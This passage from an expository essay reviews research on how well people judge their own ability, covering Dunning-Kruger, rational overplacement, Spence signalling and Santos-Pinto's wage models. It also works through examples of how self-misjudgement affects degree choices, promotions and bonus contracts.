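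Studies of job performance can instead understate how closely self-ratings track ability, because employers have already turned away some of the weakest applicants. If ability varies 1.4 times as much among applicants as among employees, a correlation of 0.22 among employees corresponds to about 0.30 among applicants. Correcting for errors in supervisors' ratings as well raises it to about 0.37, which means that the applicant with the higher self-rating in a pair would be the more able one about 62% of the time. The ratio of 1.4 is only an illustration, and an employer would need the actual ratio for its own applicants.

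Studies of students show that a narrow range of ability does not always make self-ratings look less accurate. Freund and Kasten expected lower correlations among students, who tend to be more able and more similar in ability than the general population, but found no significant difference. Patzl and colleagues found higher correlations among students. One likely reason is that students get marks and take tests more often than other people, and many participants in such studies are psychology students who learn about intelligence testing.

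### Nothing at stake

Freund and Kasten report that nearly all of their data came from settings where participants had little to gain or lose. This could make people look better or worse informed about their ability than they would be when choosing a contract. With so little at stake, they may answer carelessly, but they also have less reason to boast than in a job interview, where Freund and Kasten expect self-ratings to be less accurate.

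Unlike in a survey or an interview, people can lose money under a contract by exaggerating their ability. Economists create a similar incentive in experiments by paying people according to a scoring rule, a formula that rewards accurate statements of belief. Under one rule, a participant states their chance of passing a test and receives 100 minus 100 times the squared difference between that chance and the result, which counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Someone who believes their chance is 0.6 expects to receive 76 on average if they say so and 67 if they claim 0.9.

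This rule works for people who care only about expected pay. Because people who dislike risk may distort their answers, economists have also designed rules that pay in lottery tickets. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa's survey describes many experiments of this kind in which people remained overconfident, though in some, people's beliefs were right on average. Boasting therefore cannot account for all the error in self-ratings. But these experiments mostly measure the average direction of error, and none of the meta-analyses estimates how much higher the correlation would be with money at stake.

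A survey may also ask workers about the wrong belief. In two field studies by Schoorman and colleagues, workers' guesses of how their supervisor would rate them agreed better with the supervisor's actual ratings than their self-ratings did. Some workers evidently knew that their supervisor's opinion of them differed from their own. However, *Too good to be true?* (Cho, Berry and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of such guesses, concludes that they are generally not a valid substitute for the supervisor's own ratings.

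The belief that matters depends on what the contract rewards. A worker who thinks they are excellent but knows that their supervisor disagrees may turn down a bonus based on the supervisor's assessment and accept one based on sales. The same worker can appear modest under one contract and confident under the other, even though their belief about their ability hasn't changed.

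## Whether people overrate themselves, and who does

The correlation between self-ratings and ability cannot show whether people rate themselves too high or too low, because it stays the same if everyone's self-rating is off by the same amount. To find out, researchers compare people's beliefs about their ability with their actual ability on the same scale.

Overestimation is believing that one performed better than one did, and overplacement is believing that one ranks higher among others than one does. Suppose an applicant thinks she got 8 answers right on a quiz and a rival got 6, when both got 7. She has overestimated her score by 1. She has also overplaced herself by 2, because she believes she is 2 ahead when the two are level.

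Many studies of overplacement count how many people put themselves above the median, the middle of the group, without checking their actual ranks. In 1981, Ola Svenson asked drivers to rank themselves against the others in the room. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, report that 77% of his Swedish drivers thought they were safer than the median and 69% thought they were more skilful. Psychologists long took such figures as proof that people overrate themselves, since only half of a group can be above its median.

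### Hard tasks and easy ones

People who overestimate their own performance often underrate themselves relative to others, and vice versa. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) paid 82 people to take eighteen ten-question quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant, and earned more for accurate estimates.

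On the hard quizzes, participants overestimated their scores, averaging 0.71 but thinking they had scored 1.50. They also underplaced themselves by 1.36, because they thought the other person had done much better. On the easy quizzes, they averaged 8.86 and thought they had scored 8.64, but overplaced themselves by 0.48. On the medium quizzes, their errors in estimating their scores and in placing themselves were both close to zero.

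Moore and Healy argue that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand. If everyone expects a score of 5 but the quiz is hard and everyone gets 1, a participant who senses that it went badly might guess 2 for themselves and 3 for everyone else. On an easy quiz where everyone gets 9, they might guess 8 for themselves and 7 for everyone else. Scores close to zero also leave little room for underestimation, which may explain some of the result on the hard quizzes.

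The distinction matters for pay. If a job is harder than applicants expect, too many of them may accept pay that includes a bonus for reaching a sales target, because they overestimate how much they will sell. Once they have tried the job, too few may compete for a promotion that goes to the top salesperson, because they think their coworkers find it easier.

### Kruger and Dunning's four studies

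In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) studied which people overrate themselves most. They gave Cornell students tests and asked them to estimate their percentile, meaning the percentage of their peers they had outperformed. In the humour test, students rated thirty jokes and were scored by how well their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The other tests had right answers. The table shows the results for the quarter of students who did worst.

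| Test | Students in the study | Actual percentile of the bottom quarter | Percentile they believed | Correct answers, actual and believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 | – |
| Logic | 45 | 12 | 62 | 9.6 and 14.2 of 20 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 9.2 and 12.9 of 20 |
| Logic puzzles with cards | 140 | 13 | 53 | 0.3 and 5.5 of 10 |

Students in the top quarter ranked themselves too low relative to others. On the grammar test they were at the 89th percentile but put themselves at the 70th, although they estimated their number of correct answers well.

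Kruger and Dunning argue that people who lack a skill often also lack the knowledge to notice that they lack it. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and see nothing wrong with the sentence. To test this, they invited the top and bottom quarters of the grammar study back to mark tests by five other students. The top students' marks had a correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students' marks. After seeing the other tests, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom students did not lower theirs.

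In the last study, half the students received a short lesson in solving the card puzzles and then reviewed their earlier answers. Among students in the bottom quarter, those who had the lesson cut their estimate of their correct answers from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who did an unrelated task instead raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

The argument applies best where doing a task and judging it take the same knowledge. Kruger and Dunning point out that a bad golfer can see where the ball went, and that few people think they can translate Slovenian proverbs. By the same reasoning, a bad copy editor is less likely than a slow sprinter to recognize their own lack of ability.

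### The same pattern without any difference in insight

People with very low scores have little room to underestimate themselves. If self-ratings track scores only loosely, low scorers' ratings will also be closer to the middle, on average, than their scores are, which is called regression to the mean. Kruger and Dunning replied that regression to the mean should produce errors of similar size at the top and the bottom, but the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large as those at the top.

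Joachim Krueger (a different person from Justin Kruger) and Ross Mueller answered in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) that regression combined with a tendency to feel better than average would produce this imbalance. Suppose everyone guesses their percentile by the same rule. They start at 50, move 0.3 points toward their true percentile for every point it differs from 50, and then add a bias that everyone shares.

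| Quarter of the group | True percentile | Guess with no bias | Guess with a bias of +15 | Guess with a bias of −15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 39 | 54 | 24 |
| Second | 37.5 | 46 | 61 | 31 |
| Third | 62.5 | 54 | 69 | 39 |
| Top | 87.5 | 61 | 76 | 46 |

With no bias, the bottom quarter guesses 26 points too high and the top quarter 26 points too low. With a bias of +15, the bottom quarter guesses 41 points too high and the top quarter 11 too low, although everybody has the same insight into their own ability. With a bias of −15, the top quarter makes the larger error. Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman found this reversal in 2006 on tasks that participants thought were difficult.

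Regression has two possible sources, with different consequences for an employer. The first is noise in the test. Some people score badly because they had a bad day, so their high opinion of themselves is partly justified. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls the underlying mistake "double dipping", because researchers use one score both to rank people and to calculate their errors. The second source is weak self-knowledge, in which case the less able really do overrate themselves and only the reason is uncertain.

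In *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008), Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Dunning and Kruger, asked 124 students to estimate their results on a course exam, and used a second exam to measure how much scores varied by chance. Correcting for this variation reduced the bottom quarter's overplacement only from about 49 percentile points to about 44, so most of the error was real. They also found that the weakest quarter at a debating tournament thought they had won 59% of their debates when they had won 22%. Krueger and Mueller, however, had found that a similar correction for chance removed a good deal of the error in their own data.

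Ehrlinger and colleagues also tested whether poor performers knew how badly they had done but would not admit it. They offered students $100 for stating exactly how many of twenty logic questions they had answered correctly. Nobody won the money, and the offer made estimates no more accurate. They separately calculated that students in the bottom quarter would have put themselves at the 28th percentile instead of the 58th had they known their own scores. Knowing other students' scores would have made their estimates slightly less accurate, so their main mistake was overestimating their own scores.

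None of this shows that less able people have worse insight into their own ability, because the rule in the table would give similar results even on a perfectly accurate test. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020), Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski therefore looked for other signs. If low scorers have less insight, their self-ratings should be more scattered than high scorers' or should follow their scores less closely. In a sample of the general public, they found much less evidence for the effect than Kruger and Dunning had.

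Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated two of the original studies, one on grammar and one on logic, with about 4,000 people in each. In both, a model in which low performers are worse at telling whether an answer is right fitted the results better than one in which everyone is equally good at it.

So the less able do overrate themselves on many tasks, but mostly because people in general know their own ability poorly and tend to be optimistic about it. The less able probably also have less insight into their ability on tasks such as grammar, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Even on these tasks, averages can hide many accurate self-estimates. An article on Social Science Space by one of the critics reports that nearly 80% of unskilled students in his team's data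 estimated their ability fairly well.

### How most people can reasonably rank themselves above the median

The less able can overrate themselves even when everyone reasons correctly. In the sales job example, workers whose hints were right 80% of the time had beliefs that were correct on average. Yet the less able put their chance of success at 0.53 on average, when it was 0.4, and the able put theirs at 0.67, when it was 0.8.

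Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, make a similar argument about the drivers. In their example, a third of drivers are bad, a third are average and a third are good, and their probabilities of causing an accident in a given period are 0.8, 0.4 and 0. No driver knows at first which kind they are. After one period, 60% of drivers have had no accident. Each of them can work out that their chance of being a good driver is now 5/9, so all of them can reasonably place themselves in the top third.

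This has a limit, because rational beliefs have to average out to the truth. If a share x of a group believe they have at least a chance q of being in the top y, then q times x cannot exceed y. Suppose that people who claim a rank think they have at least an even chance of holding it. Svenson's Swedish drivers could then be rational, since half of 77% is less than 50%. So could the college professors in a survey that Ehrlinger and colleagues cite, 94% of whom thought their work was above average. But at a company mentioned in the same paper, 42% of engineers put their work in the top 5%. Their beliefs cannot all be rational, since half of 42% is 21%, which is more than 5%.

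Svenson's American drivers also fail this test, because 82.5% of them placed themselves in the top 30% for skill. But nobody knows how sure they were. *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) dealt with this by having people bet. In the study, 129 people saw sample questions from an easy quiz and chose between winning $10 if they ranked high enough on it and entering a draw for $10 with known odds.

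When the alternative was a draw with a 50% chance of winning, 74% of people preferred to bet on finishing in the top half, which could happen in a rational group. When the draw offered a 60% chance, only 64% still bet on themselves, so many of those who thought they were above the median were evidently not very sure of it. When the bet was on finishing in the top 30%, 52% preferred it to a draw with a 50% chance. Up to 60% of a rational group could make that choice, but at least half of those who made it would then finish in the top 30%, and only 33% did.

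In a second experiment, 74 students stated their chance of finishing in the top half, under a rule that rewarded honest answers. Their answers averaged 67% when they should have averaged about 50%. Students who had answered all five questions correctly on a practice quiz put their chance at 71%, and 71% of them finished in the top half. Those with three or four correct answers were almost as confident, but only about 40% succeeded. This supports Kruger and Dunning's finding and avoids the problem of using the same quiz to rank students and measure the outcome, but only 36 students had three or four correct answers.

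The evidence of overplacement is still inconclusive. In an earlier version of their paper, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009) reported a single experiment and could not reject the hypothesis that participants were rational. People may also enjoy betting on themselves, and someone in the second experiment who overstated their chance by 30 percentage points lost less than 54 cents on average. In the published version (2015), they therefore conclude only that the results don't fit rational people "who care only about money".

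### Why feedback may not correct the error

Even experienced workers may not know how good they are. Kruger and Dunning suggest several reasons, including that people seldom hear from others that they are bad at something, and that someone who fails can blame bad luck or lack of effort. Moore and Healy's participants saw their scores after every quiz but did not get steadily better at judging their performance over eighteen rounds. However, they had little chance to learn because the topic and difficulty kept changing.

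Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers in a firm who competed repeatedly in a tournament with large rewards and learned their relative performance each time. The managers still made overconfident predictions about the next round. An earlier version, by Raymond, Huffman and Shvets (2017), compares these predictions with those a rational person would have made from each manager's past results, and rejects the idea that the managers reasoned this way. Benoît and Dubra's objection is therefore weaker against this study than against a survey of drivers.

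The managers also remembered their past results as better than they were, and those with rosier memories tended to be more overconfident. Huffman and colleagues think people may distort their memories to protect a belief they want to hold. The link between memory and confidence fits this explanation, but it could also arise if confident managers fill gaps in their memory with good results. The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky?* describes similar findings from three studies of about 900 stock investors, who remembered their returns as better than they had been.

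Misjudgements of ability can last even without distorted memories. Lemoine (2024), in *Rationally misplaced confidence*, shows that both overconfidence and underconfidence can persist among people who learn rationally, if effort is more productive for more able workers. Suppose output is ability times effort, plus luck. A worker who underrates their ability sees little point in trying, so their output depends mostly on luck and they learn little about their ability from it. An overconfident worker tries harder and learns faster. But if harder work also makes results much more variable, the overconfident worker may learn more slowly.

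### Errors an employer can correct for

The bonus contract in the sales job pays a base of 20 plus 60 for success. Among workers who know their own chances, the less able expect 44 from it and the able expect 68. If the alternative is a fixed wage between those figures, the less able will choose the wage and the able will choose the bonus contract.

Suppose everyone overestimates their chance of success by 0.15. The less able then expect to earn 53 from the bonus contract, and the able expect 77. With a fixed wage of 50, everyone would take the bonus contract, but any fixed wage between 53 and 77 would separate the two types. The employer could also keep the fixed wage at 50 and cut the bonus to 40, so that the less able expect 42 and the able expect 58. Able workers would actually earn 52 on average, still more than the fixed wage.

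Suppose that the less able put their chance at 0.62 and the able put theirs at 0.68. The gap is roughly the one found on Kruger and Dunning's logic test, where the bottom quarter put themselves at the 62nd percentile and the top quarter at the 68th. The fixed wage must then lie between about 57 and 61. Errors that vary with ability thus shrink the range of workable wages to less than 4, whereas a shared bias moved the range but left it 24 wide. Beliefs also differ among equally able workers, so even a wage within the narrower range would sort workers badly.

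To correct for a shared bias, the employer needs to know its size and direction for the job in question, and Moore and Healy's results suggest that the direction depends on how hard the job is. If an employer assumed a bias of 0.15 and set the fixed wage at 70, but applicants judged themselves accurately, they would all choose the fixed wage.

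## Choosing a degree or test on a mistaken view of oneself

People often act on what they believe about their own ability long before an employer offers them a contract, for instance when they decide whether to take a degree. Economists call such a decision a signal if it takes the worker time, effort or money and employers infer ability from it.

### A degree that only the able want

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives an example in which less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. The money and strain of studying for y units total y for a less able worker but only y/2 for an able one. Studying does not raise their output.

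Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who has completed y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers would keep 2 − y* if they took the degree and 1 if they didn't, so they don't take it when y* is above 1. Able workers would keep 2 − y*/2 with the degree, so they take it when y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore leads only able workers to take the degree, and employers are right to expect graduates to produce 2.

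With a requirement of 1.2, able workers keep 1.4. If half of all workers are able and nobody studies, everyone earns 1.5, so the degree leaves both types worse off, much like Stiglitz's test. If only a quarter are able, the wage without degrees is 1.25, so able workers gain from the degree.

Spence calls it a critical assumption that study costs less for more productive workers. Students must also know which cost is theirs. A student who thinks they are able with probability p expects the degree to cost y*(1 − p/2). At the same wages, they take it if p is at least 2 − 2/y*, which is one third when the requirement y* is 1.2, two thirds when it is 1.5, and about 95% when it is 1.9. All three requirements sort workers equally well when everyone knows their own ability.

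Evidence on whether employers treat education as a signal is mixed. Weiss (1995), in *Human Capital vs. Signalling Explanations of Wages*, cites Joseph Altonji's finding that, among American high-school graduates, taking a normal load of courses instead of none did not raise later wages. Weiss concludes that what people learn at secondary school cannot explain why those who stay longer earn more. Santos-Pinto (2011), in *Labor Market Signaling and Self-Confidence*, cites a study of the GED, a certificate for people who left high school early. Using differences in states' pass marks, the study estimated that the certificate's value as a signal raised the earnings of young white dropouts near the pass mark by 10 to 19%. But Santos-Pinto also cites Fabian Lange's estimate that employers learn about workers' ability quickly, which would mean that signalling accounts for only a small share of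 the private gain from schooling.

### Imitating another type in good faith

A less able worker who mistakenly believes they are able will take the degree. Squintani (1999) shows in *On-the-Job Signalling and Self-Confidence* that this mistake cannot benefit the worker, and the argument applies to any signalling model.

Let a worker of type θ choose a signal s, such as a length of study, and let employers respond with f(s), such as a wage. The worker's payoff is u_θ(s, f(s)), which depends on their true type. In equilibrium, a worker who knows they are of type θ chooses s\*(θ), and employers respond according to f\*. A worker of type θ who believes they are of type θ′ chooses s\*(θ′). If the two types choose the same signal anyway, the mistake changes nothing. If they choose different signals, the self-selection constraint requires that

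u_θ(s\*(θ′), f\*(s\*(θ′))) ≤ u_θ(s\*(θ), f\*(s\*(θ))).

The left side of the inequality is what the mistaken worker gets, and the right side is what they would have got if they had known their type. An honest mistake leads to the same study costs and wage as a lie, so it is no more profitable. With a requirement of 1.2, a less able worker who takes the degree keeps 0.8 instead of 1 in either case. The inequality also covers underconfidence, since an able worker who skips the degree keeps 1 instead of 1.4.

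The argument compares two workers within one equilibrium. It doesn't show that workers would be better off in a different equilibrium, or in a market where nobody misjudged their own ability. It also concerns expected utility, so an overconfident worker may still end up in a higher position than one with an accurate self-assessment. Squintani cites a model by Flåm and Risa in which this happens because people can retake tests they have failed. In Juan Dubra's model, mild optimism helps impatient jobseekers, who would otherwise accept a poor offer too soon.

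### Losing heart after a failed test

Squintani also models workers over time. An employee can take any number of pass-or-fail tests and choose the difficulty of each. The tests are free and always accurate, but they take a little time. A worker who passes a test at level 70 can get a wage of 70 at another firm, and their current firm decides what to offer to keep them. A worker who knows their ability is 70 takes the test at 70, passes and earns 70, because they would fail a harder test and an easier one would lead to a lower wage.

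Now suppose a worker knows only that their ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 90. Their best first test is at about 70. If they pass, their ability is 80 on average, and if they fail, it is 60. The firm immediately offers them that average, because a patient worker could expect to reach it by taking more tests. They earn 70 on average, which is fair given what they knew, though workers with abilities of 71 and 89 both get 80.

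A less confident worker, whose range is 57 to 67, would take a test at 62. If they copied the confident worker and took the test at 70, they would certainly fail, and the firm would offer them 60, less than the 62 they can expect from their own test. But if the confident worker's range were 60 to 80, the firm would offer 65 to anyone who failed at 70, so the less confident worker would do better by taking that test and failing it.

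Squintani concludes that unsure but unbiased workers separate fully only if the less confident worker's range is at most half as wide as the confident worker's. The less confident worker's average must also be lower by no more than a quarter of the confident worker's range. The derivation assumes that a worker who copies another accepts whatever the firm offers after the test. If they can refuse, separation is even harder. In the example, the confident worker could take the test at 62, accept 59.5 after failing, and continue testing after passing. They would then get about 71 on average instead of 70.

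Overconfident workers do worse. Suppose a worker's ability lies between 57 and 67, but they believe it lies between 50 and 90. They take the test at 70 and fail. They now put their ability at 60 on average, when the true average is 62, and they accept an offer of 60. They had a 70% chance of passing a test at 60, and passing would have raised their wage, but they no longer think it worth trying. The firm knows that many workers who fail have overrated themselves, and it profits by hiring them before they learn their true ability.

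The worker becomes discouraged because the range of abilities they thought possible was so wide. Someone who believed their ability was between 65 and 75 would still estimate it at 67.5 after failing at 70, and would continue to overrate themselves. Squintani's conditions for separation exclude this case because they require more confident workers to be less certain.

Overconfident workers also cause delays for others. When a worker passes the first test, the firm cannot tell whether their confidence is justified, so it makes no acceptable offer until they have failed a harder test. If the tests are training courses that raise output, overconfident workers waste time on courses they cannot finish, and discouraged workers skip some they could have finished.

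These losses depend on the firm having some power over its employees' pay. Squintani conjectures that if several firms bid for each worker, and all knew how much workers overrate themselves, wages would match the firms' own estimates of ability, and workers' confidence might not matter. If the firms did not know this, workers could be underpaid even with competition.

### Pay when some graduates overrate themselves

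Santos-Pinto adds workers who misjudge themselves to Spence's model. Some less able workers expect study to be as easy for them as it is for able workers, and some able workers expect it to be as hard as it is for the less able. Employers cannot tell who is mistaken, but they know how common each mistake is.

Suppose able workers produce 2 and less able workers produce 1, and that 20% of graduates are less able while 10% of non-graduates are able. Competition makes each group's wage equal its average output, so graduates earn 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and non-graduates earn 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The pay gap is 0.7, compared with 1 when everyone knows their own ability, a narrowing that economists call wage compression.

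A smaller pay difference also reduces the study needed to separate the types. The requirement must now lie between 0.7 and 1.4, instead of between 1 and 2. The table assumes that it settles at the lowest workable level in each case.

| Workers | Number | Output | Wage | Wage minus cost of study | The same if everyone knew their ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able and know it | 80 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.45 | 1.5 |
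| Less able but believe they are able | 20 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Able but believe they are less able | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Less able and know it | 90 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |

Pay is compressed only among workers who judge their own ability correctly. Among those who misjudge it, the less able earn 0.7 more than the able.

The overconfident workers in the table do better than they would if everybody knew their own ability. This is consistent with Squintani's argument because, within this equilibrium, they do no better than less able workers who skip the degree. They gain because ten able workers underrated themselves, which raised the wage of everyone without a degree.

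Workers as a whole also gain slightly, because output is the same but the total cost of study falls from 45 to 42. Santos-Pinto finds that mistaken beliefs can raise welfare in this way when the two types are fairly similar and not too many people are overconfident, but only if some able workers underrate themselves. If none did, the wage for people without degrees would stay at 1, the requirement would be 0.8, able workers who judged themselves correctly would keep 1.4 instead of 1.5, and nobody would gain. If employers used degrees to assign people to different jobs, mistaken beliefs would also put workers in the wrong jobs.

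Real pay is compressed, too. In a survey of 184 American firms by Carl Campbell and Kunal Kamlani, pay differences between otherwise identical workers were about half as large as differences in productivity. But unions, minimum wages and concerns about fairness could also produce this compression. Santos-Pinto's model also implies that compression fades as employers see what workers produce, but Santos-Pinto acknowledges that the evidence may not support this. In one set of American data, a 10% rise in a worker's productivity raised their wage by only 2.6%.

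### Men's and women's pay

Santos-Pinto then supposes that men and women are equally able, but that some less able men overrate themselves and some able women underrate themselves. As a result, more men than women take degrees. In the example above, this would not affect average pay, because study adds nothing to output and competition makes each sex's average wage equal its average output. A pay gap appears only if education raises productivity, because men would then produce more on average, as more of them have studied.

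This is the result in most of the cases that Santos-Pinto examines, but women can also earn more than men on average. This happens when ability and education add to output separately, the two types are fairly similar, more than two thirds of workers are able, and men's overconfidence is rare enough compared with women's underconfidence. Underconfident women raise the pay of women without degrees, so other able women have to study longer to stand out, which makes them more productive. Women can also earn more when education is more productive for abler people, because widespread overconfidence among men lowers the pay of male graduates and able men respond by studying less.

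The model fits the choice of subject better than the choice of whether to study at all. By 2007, about 20.5 million American women held bachelor's degrees, compared with 18.4 million men, but women were only about two thirds as likely to major in science, mathematics, engineering, business or economics. Santos-Pinto cites Shelley Correll's finding that men were more likely to think they were good at mathematics than women with the same mathematics grades and test scores.

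### Winning promotion with less ability

Employers can also send signals about workers by promoting them. As in Stiglitz's model, rival firms can infer a worker's ability from the promotion and bid up the wage. *Overconfidence and Gender Gaps in Career Outcomes* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2026) applies this idea to two recruits who compete for one promotion and differ only in confidence. The overconfident recruit works harder and wins more often, but has lower expected ability when promoted.

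The two recruits' abilities come from the same distribution, and neither recruit knows their own ability. Output depends on ability multiplied by effort, so confidence encourages effort, as in Lemoine's model. The work also builds skill. After seeing both recruits' output, the firm promotes the one it expects to be more productive in future, so its decision is unbiased.

The working version, Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2025), contains a numerical example in which ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The overconfident recruit chooses an effort of 0.324 and his rival 0.308. Each unit of effort adds 2 units of skill, so he gains a skill lead of about 0.03. He can therefore win promotion with slightly less ability than his rival, and his expected ability if promoted is 0.656, compared with 0.677 for his rival. His chance of promotion is 53%, though he believes it is 70%. Whether or not he is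 promoted, he earns slightly more than his rival would in the same position, because other firms know he has practised more.

In this example he is better off, even after accounting for his extra effort, than if neither recruit were overconfident. When a unit of effort builds only a quarter as much skill, he is slightly worse off. Any gain depends on other people knowing about his overconfidence. If their expectations were fixed, he would do better to work less, for the same reason that a mistaken student does better without the degree.

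The effect disappears if ability and effort add to output separately, as in Holmström's model, because both recruits then work equally hard. The differences in the example are also small. Bastani and colleagues cite an estimate by Adamecz-Völgyi and Shure that men's overconfidence explains 5 to 11% of the gender gap in top jobs, and they do not present overconfidence as the main cause of gender gaps.

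### A course that students can fail

In Spence's model, anyone who starts a degree finishes it. *A Sorting-cum-Learning Model of Education* (Weiss, 1983) assumes instead that students know their ability imperfectly, though better than employers do, and face a pass-or-fail test at the end. *Education as a test* (Weiss, 1985) notes that schooling then sorts people both by the level they aim for and by whether they succeed.

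Suppose half of all school-leavers are able, and each has a hint about their ability that is right 80% of the time. Only those with a favourable hint enrol. Able students pass the final exam with probability 0.9 and less able ones with probability 0.3. About 92% of those who pass are then able, compared with 36% of those who fail and 20% of those who never enrolled. If an able worker produces 2, a less able one produces 1, and employers pay expected output, the three groups earn about 1.92, 1.36 and 1.2. Students who fail still earn more than those who never enrolled, because enrolling is evidence of ability.

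The exam can separate the two groups even when study costs everyone the same. Enrolling raises expected pay by 0.6 for someone with a favourable hint but by only 0.4 for someone with an unfavourable one, who is more likely to fail. If the course costs 0.5, only people with a favourable hint will enrol. Without the exam, enrolling would raise both groups' pay by the same amount, so no single price could separate them.

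A less able person who is certain they are able will also enrol. They expect to earn 1.87 but earn 1.53 on average, which leaves 1.03 after the cost of the course, compared with 1.2 if they had not enrolled.

Weiss's model implies that the pay ratio between those who succeed and those who fail should rise with the level of education. Weiss reports that this pattern is pronounced at high levels of education in the Netherlands. In American data, able men gained more than twice as much from post-secondary education as less able men, apparently because they were more likely to finish.

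In a later model by Hans Hvide, workers can prove their ability through performance pay as well as education. Santos-Pinto reports that workers of middling ability then get an education, while the most able skip it. *Efficient Tuition Fees and Examinations*, a 2008 article, also assumes that students have only an imprecise idea of their own ability. If everyone can see the results of admission tests, the college can rely on fees alone to decide who enrols, but if only the college sees them, the best policy combines fees with selection.

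### Studying to find out

Students may also enrol to learn what they are good at. Suppose Spence's requirement is 1.5 and a student thinks there is a 60% chance that they are able. If they had to finish the course, they would expect to lose 0.05 by enrolling. But suppose they discover how hard they find it after a fifth of the course, and can then leave and earn 1. They will finish and gain 0.25 if they are able, or leave and lose 0.3 if they aren't. On average they gain 0.03, so it makes sense to enrol, even though four in ten students like them will drop out. Charles Manski made the general argument in 1989, treating college as an experiment on one's ability to graduate.

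*Finding Out Who You Are* (Park, 2022) presents a model in which education only gives students noisy information about their talents. This information benefits society as well as the student, because it leads people to more suitable careers. Park also uses data on 14,447 American students surveyed near the start and end of high school. Among those who took advanced science classes, confidence in their scientific ability fell relative to that of other students. Park takes this as a sign that the classes taught students about their own ability. But some of the fall may be regression to the mean, since the students who chose these classes began with unusually high confidence.

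Park estimates that the classes correctly encourage 91% of students with a talent for science, but correctly discourage only 74% of those without it. If a quarter of students are talented, the classes encourage about 42 of every 100, of whom 23 are talented. They mislead about 22, counting both the untalented students they encourage and the talented ones they discourage. If the two accuracy rates were swapped, they would mislead only about 13. Park estimates that the information raises future earnings by 5% on average, and that swapping the rates would increase this to 12%. For comparison, Park cites an estimate by Peter Arcidiacono and colleagues that college graduates would earn 33% more if they knew their abilities perfectly.

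Direct evidence comes from Ralph and Todd Stinebrickner, who repeatedly asked students from low-income families at Berea College in Kentucky what they expected. Their 2009 working paper reports that, on arrival, students greatly underestimated their chance of getting bad grades. In the published version, Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner (2012) estimate that 40% fewer students would leave between the first and second years if students learned nothing about their academic ability or grades.

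Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner (2014), in *Academic Performance and College Dropout*, attribute 45% of dropout in the first two years to what students learn about their academic performance, and a smaller share of later dropout. Most of the poor performers who left could have stayed, but they decided college was no longer worthwhile because bad grades made it less enjoyable and lowered the earnings they expected afterwards. An employer who assumes that every dropout failed out is therefore wrong about many of them. These estimates come from simulations of students at one college.

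## A bonus offered to an overconfident worker

Employers who rely on degrees cannot tell which graduates have overrated themselves. But an employer that has seen hundreds of similar recruits may know both a worker's ability and how badly the worker misjudges it, and can then tailor the terms it offers to that error.

Suppose a recruit has a 0.5 chance of success but believes it is 0.7, and the best alternative pays 50. The employer pays only for success, and the recruit doesn't mind working hard. The recruit accepts a bonus of 71.4, because 0.7 × 71.4 ≈ 50, but the bonus is worth only 35.7 on average. A recruit who knew the true chance would ask for 100, and one who believed it was 0.4 would ask for 125, which is worth 62.5 on average.

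As in Downs's model, both sides know that they disagree. In *Overconfidence and Moral Hazard*, de la Rosa (2007) points out that each side has a reason to keep its own view. Workers can tell themselves that nobody knows them better, and employers can reply that everyone claims to be above average. The worker therefore infers nothing from the terms offered, unlike the workers in Bénabou and Tirole's model, who take a bonus as bad news.

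### Signing and working hard

Let p_h be the true chance of success if the worker works hard and p_s the chance if they slack, and let b_h and b_s be what the worker believes these chances to be. The contract pays w for success and f for failure. Pay is worth u(w) or u(f) to the worker, hard work costs them c, and their alternative is worth U. The participation constraint is

b_h u(w) + (1 − b_h) u(f) − c ≥ U

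and the effort constraint is

(b_h − b_s) [u(w) − u(f)] ≥ c.

The employer's average wage bill is p_h w + (1 − p_h) f.

Santos-Pinto (2008), in *Positive Self-image and Incentives in Organisations*, separates a participation effect from an incentive effect here too. As in Downs's model, the participation effect makes overconfident workers more willing to sign, which benefits the employer whenever success pays more than failure. De la Rosa's employer therefore tends to prefer the most overconfident of several equally able applicants. If the applicants instead share the same beliefs, it picks the most able, who is also the least overconfident.

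This assumes that workers judge their alternative correctly. Suppose the alternative is a similar job that pays 100 for success and is therefore worth 50. A recruit who believes their chance is 0.7 in both jobs values the alternative at 70 and demands a bonus of 100, so the employer saves nothing.

The incentive effect can go either way, because the effort constraint depends on the difference between b_h and b_s. Overconfidence strengthens the motive to work only if

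b_h − b_s > p_h − p_s,

which means that the worker overrates what hard work adds to their chances. This is likely when effort produces more in able hands, as in Lemoine's model of learning. It is unlikely when a worker has to reach a fixed quota. A salesperson who thinks they are good enough to reach it without trying will try less.

*Positive Self-Image and Incentives in Organisations* (Santos-Pinto, 2026), a correction to the 2008 paper, states that the employer gains if overconfidence loosens both the participation constraint and the relevant constraints against choosing lower effort. The 2008 paper's matching claim about underconfident workers does not follow from the condition it used for overconfident ones.

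### What limits the bet

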